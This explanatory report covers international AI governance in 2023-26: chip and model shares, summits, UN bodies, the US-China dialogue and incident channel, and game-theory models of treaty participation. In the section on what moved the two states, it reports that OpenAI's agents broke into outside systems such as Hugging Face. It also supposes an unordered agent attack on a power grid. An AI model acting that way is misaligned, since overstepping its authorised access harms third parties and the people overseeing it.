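# Bringing powerful AI developers and states into AI governance bodies

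## What does taking part mean, and whose participation matters?

AI governance is the set of rules, institutions and customs through which governments, companies and others decide how people may build and use artificial intelligence. Most of it is recent. The first wave of guides and principles came around 2016, largely from Western technology companies, and firms and countries have since adopted hundreds, according to the legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2026) in *Architecture Without an Architect*. Governance bodies are the forums, panels, agencies and boards that discuss, set, check or enforce rules for AI. Few of the international ones can compel anyone to act, so what they achieve depends on who takes part and what the participants agree to do.

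The participation of frontier developers and leading states matters most. A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States or Alibaba and DeepSeek in China. A leading state is one that hosts frontier developers or large amounts of compute, the chips and data centres used to train and run AI models. In practice, the leading states are the United States and China. Analysts measure compute in "H100-equivalents", the number of H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, that could perform the same number of operations per second. A recent Google chip performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

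### Who holds the chips and the models

In *Geopolitics of AI*, the research group Epoch AI uses customs and production data to estimate where AI chips have ended up. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates which companies own them. Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, counts models each year, most recently in its *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The Spanish newspaper El Periódico breaks down the twenty strongest language models by country in *Estados Unidos y China lideran la carrera por la IA* (2026).

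| Measure | United States | China | Others | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where AI compute has ended up since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | about 18% | Epoch AI |
| Who owned AI compute at the end of 2025 | over 70% (five companies) | just over 5% | the rest, including smaller US owners | Epoch AI |
| Notable models released in 2025 | 50 | 30 | South Korea 5, four others 1 each | Stanford HAI |
| Twenty strongest language models, June 2026 | 10 | 9 | 1 (French) | El Periódico |

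The five companies in the second row are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Epoch AI estimates that their joint share rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, and that Google alone owns about a quarter of the world's total, some 5 million H100-equivalents. The Chinese ownership figure excludes smuggled chips. Epoch's median guess is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Even the top of that range is only about a third of Google's holdings. The joint US–Chinese share is 82% by Epoch's figures, though it is sometimes given as 90%, as in GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t*.

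The gap between the United States and China is smaller in models than in chips, but how much smaller depends on the measure. On Epoch AI's index of capability, every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. Stanford HAI, in its chapter on performance, judged the gap "effectively closed": on a leaderboard that ranks models by users' preferences, Anthropic's best model stood at 1,503 points in March 2026 and Alibaba's at 1,449. An American model, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, still took first place that October on another major ranking, the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026). The dispute matters less for governance than it seems to, because if a capability is dangerous, the participation of a developer that reaches it seven months later still counts.

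OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use, OpenAI mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most compute together used probably under half. A governance body that wants to know who is running very large training jobs therefore has reason to invite the companies that own the chips as well as the developers that rent them. The list of invitees would still be short. Companies produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, and OpenAI (19), Google (12) and Alibaba (11) together produced more than two in five.

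### Four kinds of body

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) was published when heads of AI companies and the UN Secretary-General supported creating a single global agency. It sorted the possible functions of such an agency and matched them to existing organisations. These bodies can be sorted more simply into four kinds, based on what each needs from its members.

A scientific panel gathers evidence and reports what experts agree on. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change is the usual model, and the UN's panel on AI, which first met in July 2026, has a similar task. Companies hold much of the information an AI panel needs. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, and Stanford HAI found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size or training time of several of their largest systems.

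Taking part in a discussion forum requires only attendance. The best-known example is the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where 28 countries agreed, among other things, to commission a shared scientific report. A forum's focus is also easy to change. By 2025, the summit's host had replaced "safety" with "action" in the title, and Chesterman reports that many attendees described the event as closer to a trade show.

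A standard-setting or certifying body requires more of its members, who have to change what they do. The International Civil Aviation Organization, for example, writes safety standards for air travel, which states then apply through their own regulators. An inspectorate requires the most. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors into nuclear facilities to check that states are not diverting material to weapons, and the states receive help with civilian nuclear technology in return. Chesterman proposed an AI agency on that model in 2021 and has since listed its weaknesses in *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, published by Just Security. One is that nuclear energy involves well-defined processes and specific materials, while "AI" covers almost anything. Inspectors can, however, visit and count AI chips.

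Few people expect one organisation to do all four jobs. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicted a patchwork of overlapping institutions with different members, and warned that dissatisfied countries could choose the ones that suit them. A powerful state can join the panel and attend the summit but stay out of any body that conducts inspections.

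### A ladder of participation

"Taking part" therefore covers very different degrees of commitment. Roughly from least to most demanding:

1. Attending meetings, as China did at Bletchley Park.
2. Supplying information, such as test results, incident reports or early access to a model.
3. Signing non-binding undertakings. Seven American companies did so in July 2023, when they promised the White House security testing and monitoring for bias and privacy risks.
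4. Accepting binding rules with penalties, such as the fines in the European Union's AI Act.
5. Submitting to inspection, so that compliance no longer rests on the member's own word.

Actors do not always move through the levels of participation in order. In 2026 the Trump administration provided for government scrutiny of frontier models before their release. This gave outsiders most of the access an inspector wants, but Chesterman notes that the arrangement was voluntary and the benchmarking classified. A developer in that position grants a great deal of access without accepting a duty to continue it.

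A legally binding agreement can still lack depth, which is how far an agreement requires its members to do what they would not have done anyway. A treaty that obliges a state to keep a law it would have kept anyway is binding but has no depth. A company's voluntary promise to delay a lucrative product has considerable depth if the company keeps it.

The number of members in a governance body doesn't show whether the most powerful states take part. In 2021, all 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, adopted a non-binding Recommendation on the Ethics of AI. The United States, where most of the world's AI compute is located, was outside UNESCO at the time. It rejoined in July 2023 but did not adopt the recommendation, as the Carnegie Endowment pointed out in 2024.

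Wide and shallow agreements can still be worth having. Chesterman observes that human rights law grew in the twentieth century partly because its founders sought broad participation first and heavy obligations later. The difficulty with copying this strategy is that it took decades. Broad participation can also be justified on grounds other than controlling frontier AI. According to a 2024 UN estimate, only the seven rich democracies of the G7 belonged to all seven of the most important AI governance initiatives, and about a hundred countries belonged to none. In an essay summarised in Newsroom America's *TIME Essay Warns AI Race Leaves Most of the World Behind* (2026), the Cornell researcher Aditya Vashistha argues that the billions of people in countries without frontier developers deserve a say in what AI is for. Giving these countries seats would make a body more representative, but it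 would not bring the strongest models under its rules.

### What absence does to the rules

Suppose thirty countries agree that developers must test every model for its usefulness to bioweapon makers before release, but neither the United States nor China joins. On Epoch AI's figures, the members would host at most 18% of the compute installed since 2022. Only one developer of the twenty strongest language models in June 2026 would be based in a member country. Even if every member complied, the models most likely to be dangerous would go untested, and their effects would still cross borders. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make this worse. In 2026 the best of them have lagged the best closed models by about four months on Epoch AI's index, so a developer outside the agreement that publishes its model's weights can make near-frontier ability available in every member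 country.

When a state stays out of a governance body, developers can also move work there to avoid the body's rules. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, has obtained the use of 36,000 advanced chips in Malaysia through a cloud partner, according to a Wall Street Journal report that NDTV's *How AI Is Rewriting The Global Technology Order* cites. American rules barred the export of such chips to China, but renting them in a third country was legal. ByteDance was getting around a trade restriction, so the case is weak evidence that developers would relocate to escape a safety test. It does show that training can happen far from headquarters when restrictions make it hard enough to train at home. But the United States has nearly three quarters of the compute, so a developer leaving to escape American rules would find few places with enough capacity.

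When a major power stays out of a governance body, it also does subtler damage by giving those that have joined, or might join, an argument for doing less. Governments fear that if they regulate and others do not, the industry will grow elsewhere. Chesterman gives the example of stem-cell research, in which the United States fell behind after restrictions in 2001. The same fear has already softened AI rules. France, Germany and Italy voiced misgivings about strict duties on general-purpose models while the EU was negotiating its AI Act, and Chinese officials relaxed some content rules and their enforcement to avoid holding back domestic firms. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* predicted that this fear would grow as the technology improved.

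### Why a company is a different problem from a state

A state joins a treaty only by consenting to it. If it declines, other states can only offer inducements or apply pressure. Companies generally cannot sign treaties, but a government can bind them without their consent if they are based in its territory or want to sell there. Only one of the twenty strongest models comes from the EU, but the EU can fine the makers of the others if they break its rules in its market. A government can also restrict supplies that AI developers need, as the United States has done by controlling exports of advanced chips.

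The Global Digital Compact, which UN member states adopted in September 2024, shows the gap between states and companies. The states committed themselves to making their own digital legislation comply with international law by 2030, but they could only "call on" technology companies to respect human rights and principles. Whether a developer does anything as a result depends on an individual government turning that request into law.

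In his Just Security essay, Chesterman wrote that international organisations are poorly suited to private members and often oppose their presence outright. He saw two solutions. One is to include more kinds of participants, as the World Economic Forum has tried to do with an alliance of companies, governments, academics and civil society groups. The other is to make the companies smaller, which only China had managed, in a campaign from 2020 to 2023 that wiped trillions of dollars off companies' market value and split Alibaba into six. Companies already use a third route, which few people defend, by working through a friendly government as their proxy. This is one form of regulatory capture, in which firms steer the public body that is supposed to oversee them.

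A leading state and its developers should be treated as separate participants because they can want different things. In early 2026, Anthropic and the US Department of Defense quarrelled in public after the company asked that the military not use its Claude model for lethal decisions or mass domestic surveillance. A developer may not cooperate willingly just because the US government has signed an agreement, and even one that is enthusiastic about an international body can contribute little if its government forbids it to share anything.

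### Who is "we"?

Writing on AI governance often says what "we" must do. Chesterman's 2026 review of Matthijs Maas's 600-page book *Architectures of Global AI Governance* criticizes this habit. He found "we" more than 400 times in the book, and no mention of an architect. He objects that a reason why humanity needs an institution doesn't explain why anyone able to build it would do so. States have power over markets, territory and key inputs such as chips, while a few companies decide what to build, how fast, with what safeguards, and when to release it. Neither group has an obvious motive to use its power for a common end. He writes that companies accept regulation in theory but oppose specific proposals in practice. In the UN talks on autonomous weapons, the more able governments were to deploy such weapons, the less willing they tended to be to accept even non-binding commitments.

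Maas could fairly reply, and Chesterman partly grants, that global AI governance is not starting from nothing and that institutions sometimes grow piece by piece, without anyone in charge. The weapons talks offer little support for that hope, however, since expert groups have met since 2017 and progress has been halting.

Chesterman relies heavily on the shift of power from governments to companies, but his own evidence supports a slightly different explanation. In January 2025 the Biden administration placed export controls on the weights of certain advanced models. The next administration declined to enforce them but kept the controls on chips. Washington's legal powers over the companies had not changed, only its willingness to use them. China's treatment of Alibaba suggests the same about Beijing. The two states that matter most seem to lack motive more than power, while the reverse is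 true of most other governments.

Chesterman argues that the motive for creating major institutions comes from catastrophes, as when the United Nations followed the Second World War and the International Atomic Energy Agency followed Hiroshima. He allows one clear exception, the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, where governments moved quickly without a comparable disaster. He concedes in a footnote that by mid-2026 the calculation might be shifting, after Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview raised fears about cyberattacks. That security scare was far less serious than Hiroshima, but it led an administration that had shown little interest in restraining developers to begin arranging to examine their models before release.

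## Which leading AI states take part today, and what moves them?

In 2026 the US administration began arranging to examine frontier models at home, but it also voted against a UN panel whose main job is to write reports. China voted for the panel and then founded its own AI organisation. Judged by attendance, China is the more willing of the two leading states to take part. But neither has accepted a binding international rule on how its developers build or release frontier models, and most of the bodies they could join don't ask them to.

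### Summits and a treaty, 2023 to 2026

The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Park declaration in November 2023, acknowledging that frontier AI could cause serious and even catastrophic harm. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, the United States signed a leaders' declaration and a ministerial statement on safety. China attended the ministers' meeting but signed neither. In Paris in February 2025, China signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, while the United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance warned the Paris audience that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative sector", according to the Indian newspaper Mint. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, then endorsed the declaration of the New Delhi summit in February 2026. The declaration contained only voluntary measures.

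These signatures depended on the wording of each text and on which US administration was in office. The Biden administration signed statements about safety. The Trump administration refused the Paris text but accepted the one from New Delhi, where the hosts had put "impact" in the summit's title. A government could have signed every text without changing anything at home, so the signatures are poor evidence of what either state would accept if a governance body asked for more.

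In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened for signature the first binding international treaty on AI. The treaty requires its parties to keep their use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Biden administration signed on the first day, but the United States has not ratified the treaty and so has no duty to carry it out. China has not signed.

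Even a government that ratified the treaty would keep wide discretion. The treaty exempts national security, imposes no fines, and lets each party choose whether to apply its terms directly to companies or deal with companies by other means. Under its minimum participation clause, the treaty takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members. It could take effect without either leading state, though it would then cover few frontier developers.

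### February 2026: Washington votes no

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly decided to create a scientific panel on AI and a forum for governments to discuss AI. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay opposed. The Associated Press reported that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China and Russia. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, Ukraine because it objected to a Russian member. Another 72 states did not vote. The panel includes two Chinese experts and two American academics, so it has American expertise without the American government's support.

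Lauren Lovelace, a counsellor at the US mission, told the Assembly that the panel overstepped the UN's mandate and that the UN had chosen the panel's members opaquely. She said Washington would work with "like-minded nations" rather than "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence.

Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, was blunter at the New Delhi summit later that month: "We totally reject global governance of AI." According to Mint, he argued that bureaucracies and central authorities would hold the technology back, and that governments use safety as an excuse to centralise power, which makes it more likely that AI will be used for "tyrannical control". He also argued that policies built around speculative risks protect established companies and shut developing countries out of the AI economy.

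The argument about established companies has some force against regulation, since a firm the size of Google can absorb the cost of compliance far more easily than a start-up can. But the UN panel doesn't regulate, so it didn't require Washington to cede any authority over AI. When the panel presented its first report in July, its co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. In the Brookings Institution briefing *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) describe that decision as deliberate.

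A defender of the American vote could answer that scientific panels help bring about regulation, as the climate panel did with climate treaties, and that states should object at the start. Kratsios seemed to have this in mind when he listed climate among the "risk-focused obsessions" that lead to centralisation. If so, his real objection is to what governments might later do with the panel's findings, and changing how the UN picks the panel's members would not resolve it.

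### July 2026: everyone comes to Geneva

Kratsios had also criticised the UN's new forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, for maintaining "a general atmosphere of fear". The United States still attended the Dialogue's first meeting, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. All 193 UN members had a seat, alongside companies, academics and civil society groups. The European Commission sent a director-general, and the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page listed the prime minister of Luxembourg among the featured guests. The United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, who spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty. Her speech counts as attendance, the lowest rung of the ladder.

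The meeting produced no negotiated text. Its co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September, and a second session will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) expects the next co-chairs to seek common understandings on a few priorities, but warns that the universal membership that makes the forum legitimate also pulls any agreement towards the lowest common denominator. The Dialogue has little time to overcome this, because the General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session.

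Konstantinos Komaitis, a writer on internet governance, was harsher in *The Internet Had a North Star* (2026). He wrote that the United States and China were "technically in the room" but reluctant to make collective commitments, and he blamed political unwillingness more than uncertainty about the technology. He also quoted Mahsa Alimardani of the human rights group WITNESS, who complained that some major frontier developers had stayed away.

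Developers did take part elsewhere that summer. In June, France invited executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others to a working lunch with the G7 leaders. In July, senior figures from Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and Anthropic joined the AI for Good Global Commission, a body of about 44 members that also includes heads of state from countries such as Rwanda, Estonia and Singapore. The commission's priority is the 2.2 billion people who are still offline, a worthy cause that doesn't require developers to change how they test their models.

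The UN's preparations for Geneva drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with skills, infrastructure and access) first, while most other groups put safety first. Most governments, then, come to AI governance wanting a share of the technology, and the leading states can offer them one without restraining themselves.

### Two clubs

In Shanghai in July 2025, Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization. Xi Jinping promoted it later that year at the Asia-Pacific summit, where the United States skipped the leaders' session. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in July 2026, and the organization's headquarters will probably be in Shanghai.

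Chinese officials present the organisation as a partner that helps countries build their own AI capability and narrow the "intelligence gap", rather than as an exclusive club. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning has said that AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposes dividing countries along ideological lines. This offer is close to what governments with no frontier developer told the UN they wanted.

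Experts at the Brookings discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise said the organisation had few high-level signatories, with none from the West and few from Africa, and described it as more of an optics exercise than a source of clear commitments. Their remarks are anonymous, and the forum is run by an American and a European think tank, so a Chinese official could reasonably discount the tone. The low African membership is harder to dismiss, because the організation claims to speak for the developing world. The participants also suggested that China had helped other countries more by releasing open models than through diplomacy, although commercial pressure is now pushing Chinese developers towards staged releases.

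The experts could not identify any clear obligations on members, so China can lead the organisation without accepting any new limit on Alibaba or DeepSeek.

The American counterpart is Pax Silica, a State Department initiative to secure the supply of chips, minerals and other inputs for AI. Japan, South Korea, Australia, Singapore and Israel signed its non-binding founding declaration with the United States in December 2025. By the end of its second summit in June 2026, it had 24 signatories, including Germany and the EU. The State Department says it wants to reduce "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance on suppliers who could use it as leverage, and denies that the aim is to isolate any one country.

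On 15 November 2026, four days before Donald Trump was due to meet Xi, the department also announced the San Francisco Declaration. Nine partners signed it with the United States: Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. They pledged to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology and to protect ports, energy and computer networks, according to VOA (2026), the US government's international broadcaster. Mao Ning responded by criticising closed and exclusive groupings.

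Critics at the Brookings discussion asked what Pax Silica offers its members, since it has no public framework or roadmap. Its first funding round is expected to produce three agreements worth between $1 million and $50 million each, starting with a shipment-tracking pilot in Panama's ports. Many signatories were more concerned about losing access to American frontier models, and wanted reassurance after the US government held up the release of Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model. Their worry suggests that countries join Pax Silica for access to American technology, and that Washington can cut off that access. The obligations concern trade and security, so an American developer could train and release a dangerous model without breaching any of them.

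### From Beijing to Shenzhen

While both governments were recruiting for their clubs, they also began talking to each other. Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, and a few days later China confirmed that the two states would hold a formal dialogue on AI. It would be their first official dialogue on AI under Trump. The South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reported that both governments were worried that terrorists and criminal gangs would misuse the technology.

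The first exchange took place during a trade negotiation. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met in New York on 20 September to discuss economic matters, and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions AI in one sentence, at the end. Xi arrived in Washington a few days later, and the summit produced two agreements on AI. One established a continuing dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next round in November. The other was to set up a communication channel for AI incidents.

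The two governments give nearly matching accounts of these agreements, which establish a dialogue and a channel but set no limit on what either side may build. The accounts differ in terminology. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), uses "super intelligence" or "SI", the US government's official substitute for "AI" since that month, and says Xi agreed to the term. *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, still uses "artificial intelligence".

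Trump played down the agreement. He told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that China wanted to stop American progress because America was ahead, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he added.

Expectations rose a little before the next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange would have put both states on the second rung of the ladder, supplying information. After the meeting, Trump said only that it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails", and when NBC asked what "minimum" meant, he replied that the leaders "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third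 Summit* (2026).

The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. China's account of the meeting mentions keeping AI under human control but doesn't mention limits on military systems. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that Xi and Joe Biden had already agreed in November 2024 to keep humans in charge of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement Bessent described covers far more operations than the 2024 one, but nobody has said whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm each strike.

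How much the understanding changes what either military does depends on whether a human must confirm each strike or only approve the campaign. Both militaries are trying to use AI more. The US defence secretary announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command in September, and Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its adversaries. Requiring a human to confirm each strike would slow both of them down, while requiring one only to approve the campaign would change almost nothing, because neither government was likely to let software start a war.

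The incident channel is a more modest, practical idea. If an AI agent built in one country broke into the other's power grid without anyone having ordered it to, the first country's government would need a quick and credible way to say that it had not ordered the attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher who raised a case like this in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, called the channel "a step in the right direction", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The investor Stephen Wu told the same reporters that its value would depend on whether the two sides define an "incident" and on who sits at each end. In mid-November the channel was still not working, and the two governments were relying on direct contact between senior officials.

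The table sets each of these acts against the ladder of participation.

| Body or agreement | United States | China | What it asks for | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits, 2023–26 | Signed at Bletchley, Seoul and New Delhi; refused in Paris | Signed at Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi; did not sign in Seoul | Non-binding undertakings | Four declarations made |
| Council of Europe convention | Signed, not ratified | Not signed | Binding rules, without fines | Binds neither state |
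| UN scientific panel | Voted against | Voted for | Information | Working; first report in July |
| UN Global Dialogue | Attended at working level | Attended | Attendance | Working; next session in May 2027 |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Outside | Founder | No clear duties | Founding agreement signed |
| Pax Silica | Founder | Outside | Non-binding undertakings on supply chains | Working; port pilot planned |
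| US–China AI dialogue | Party | Party | Attendance, perhaps information | Begun |
| US–China incident channel | Party | Party | Information | Announced; not working in mid-November |
| Human control of military AI | Announced by Bessent | Confirmed only in general terms | Non-binding undertaking | No published text |

### What moved them?

The American position changed less in 2026 than the move from total rejection in February to an agreement with China in September suggests. In Shenzhen, Trump still opposed "any form of globalist regulation", which is also Kratsios's view. A phone line to Beijing gives no authority to anyone, and either side can stop answering. The narrower question is why a government that would not support a UN panel, partly for fear of authoritarian influence, agreed to discuss AI risks with the most powerful authoritarian state.

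Safety incidents are the obvious explanation for the talks, and they fit the claim that institutions need a crisis. In spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability caused alarm. Over the summer, it emerged that OpenAI's agents had broken into outside systems, including the AI platform Hugging Face and an Australian government data portal. The talks had already been agreed by then, so the break-ins cannot have started them, though the earlier alarm might have. The break-ins may still have shaped what the talks produced. In May the stated worry was criminals and terrorists, but by September the main result was a channel for incidents, which a government would want after seeing agents attack targets nobody had given them. The evidence is circumstantial, and Xi was still speaking about misuse in September.

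Kyle Chan of Brookings instead argues in The Straits Times that Trump's confidence that America is ahead "gives him more leeway" to approve discussions. Trump put the lead at a year or more, longer than the seven-month average that Epoch AI measured up to the end of 2025. But American officials were just as confident in February, when Lovelace called the United States the world leader in AI while voting against the panel, so confidence can't explain why Washington changed course between winter and spring. It does help explain why the agreements are so shallow, since Trump gave the lead as his reason for not opening up.

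Chinese state media and commentators claim the reverse, that Washington sought talks because it feared it was losing. Their argument, reported in Asia Times (2026), relies on the partnerships China formed with 28 countries in Shanghai in July. Trump had agreed to the dialogue two months before that, which counts against their claim. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials suggest a more mundane motive, that talks give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. A government can want such insight whether it is winning or losing. But China can want the same insight into the United States, and Trump has said he doesn't want to share.

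Trade diplomacy is the most plausible explanation for the timing. The AI talks advanced at meetings where the two governments were also bargaining over tariffs, farm goods and rare earths. The Treasury secretary, who leads the American side in the trade talks, became the main spokesman on AI. In September the leaders extended their trade truce by two months, to 10 January 2027. An AI dialogue was easy to add to a relationship that both presidents wanted to present as a success.

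There is little sign, however, that either side traded AI concessions for commercial ones. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* observed that the new Board of Trade seemed designed for "non-sensitive goods", which left out chips and AI. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. The timing suggests that Washington was not offering commercial concessions in return for Chinese cooperation on AI safety. The meeting went ahead anyway, so Beijing evidently thought the talks worth having without relief on chips.

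Domestic pressure is the weakest explanation for the September agreements, though it may matter more in future. Trump's party lost both houses of Congress in November, after the channel and the dialogue had been agreed. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group linked the losses to the Shenzhen talks through agriculture. He told Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, that a deal on farm goods would help Trump in farming states, and that AI and chips were much harder to advance. Some members of Congress want far more than a hotline. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative, called in late November for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. There is also pressure against strict rules. After Shenzhen, Trump said he was open to reasonable rules but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value",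 as Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent*.

China's conduct is easier to explain. Beijing has joined or founded bodies that require little of it. A direct dialogue with Washington also requires little, and it gives China standing as one of the two countries that matter most. If talks slowed American developers, China would gain time to catch up, which is what Trump accuses it of wanting. Even if he is right, Chinese concern about safety may still be sincere. The Brookings participants noted that categories of risk from the international safety reports, such as misuse and malfunction, already appear in Chinese AI law. They disagreed about whether Chinese policymakers would take catastrophic risk seriously before seeing evidence of human-level AI.

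Events in the next few weeks could test the trade explanation. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in Miami in December, and the truce expires on 10 January. If the truce collapses and the two governments still staff the incident channel, something other than trade is sustaining the AI talks.

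## Why might an actor that is ahead refuse to join?

Trump's remark that a country in the lead doesn't open its work to others rests on a simple calculation. Nobody can force a powerful state to sign an agreement, so it will sign only if joining leaves it at least as well off as staying out. This condition is the participation constraint:

value of joining ≥ value of staying out

An agreement can change what an actor gains by staying out of it. When other states make their developers test new models for dangerous abilities, a state that stays out also becomes safer, without paying for the tests. Staying out therefore becomes more attractive as the agreement becomes more effective.

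### Ten states and a shared danger

The economist Scott Barrett developed the standard model of this problem for environmental treaties. He used it in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) to conclude that treaties can do little when many countries share a resource. His later version, in *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1997), requires little more than arithmetic.

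In Barrett's model, each state first decides whether to sign. The members then decide together whether to restrain themselves, based on what gives them the highest joint payoff. Finally, each outsider decides for itself. Barrett assumes that members always keep their word, so the agreement can fail only if too few states sign. A coalition is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

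Suppose there are ten identical states, and each state that restrains itself loses 3.5 but gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 1. No state would restrain itself alone, because it would lose 3.5 and gain only 1. Three states wouldn't agree to restrain themselves together either, since each would gain 3 and lose 3.5. Four states would, because each would gain 4 and lose 3.5, for a net gain of 0.5. The six states outside the agreement would also gain 4 but lose nothing.

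Once four of the ten states have joined, no state gains by joining or leaving. If a member left, the other three would stop restraining themselves, and the state that left would get 0 instead of 0.5. An outsider that joined would get 5 but give up 3.5, for a net 1.5 instead of the 4 it gets by staying out. So membership stays at four, although each state would get 6.5 if all ten joined.

The four stay together only because the agreement would collapse if one of them left. If one state left a coalition of seven, the other six would still do better by carrying on than by stopping, so the state that left would keep most of the benefit without having to restrain itself. A stable coalition is therefore just large enough to be worth having. The table shows what happens when restraint requires each state to give up more or less, while its benefit stays at 1 per state.

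| Cost of restraint | Stable membership | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | Each would get if all ten joined | Share of the possible gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 8.5 | 20% |
| 3.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 6.5 | 40% |
| 8.5 | 9 | 0.5 | 9 | 1.5 | 90% |

Only two states join when there is a lot to gain, compared with nine when there is little. When restraint requires little sacrifice, it is worthwhile even for two states, and once they have committed, no other state has a reason to join.

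Nearly every country belongs to the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals. Barrett explains that the benefit of a ban was so large relative to its cost that every industrial country would have wanted one even if no other country acted. The treaty still had to make a ban attractive to poorer countries and stop production from moving to states outside it. An AI agreement would be as easy to reach only if the leading states already wanted to restrain their own developers.

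### When one state has more to give up

Unlike the identical states in Barrett's model, AI powers differ from one another. Suppose one of the ten states is a leader whose restraint still gives every state 1, but which loses 6 by holding back because it gives up more sales or military advantage than the others. A coalition then needs at least six members for their combined gain from the leader's restraint to make up for the leader's loss.

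With six members, the leader gains 6 and gives up 6 by restraining itself, so it nets nothing, while each of the five ordinary members nets 2.5. An ordinary member would get 4 by leaving. The leader would then stop restraining itself, but the other four ordinary members would continue, because each one's restraint is worth 5 to the remaining group and that member gives up only 3.5. The leader would also gain by leaving, since it would get 5 without restraining itself. Side payments within the group can't fix this, because the six would need a total of 25 to make staying worthwhile and their coalition produces only 12.5.

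Only the coalition of four ordinary states survives, with the leader outside and getting 4. If all ten states joined and restrained themselves, the leader would gain 10 and lose 6, which also leaves it with 4, so it would have no reason to prefer even a universal agreement to free riding on a small one.

The example is more pessimistic than reality in one respect, because it assumes every state's restraint is equally valuable. Most of the strongest AI models come from two countries, so restraint by those two is worth more to other states, which may be willing to pay for it.

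### Are small coalitions inevitable?

Economists still mostly accept Barrett's pessimism about international environmental agreements. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation*, a paper from October 2026, describes the usual result as grim and attributes it to free riding. But Karp and Simon (2012) showed in *Participation Games and international environmental agreements* that the result depends on what economists assume about costs.

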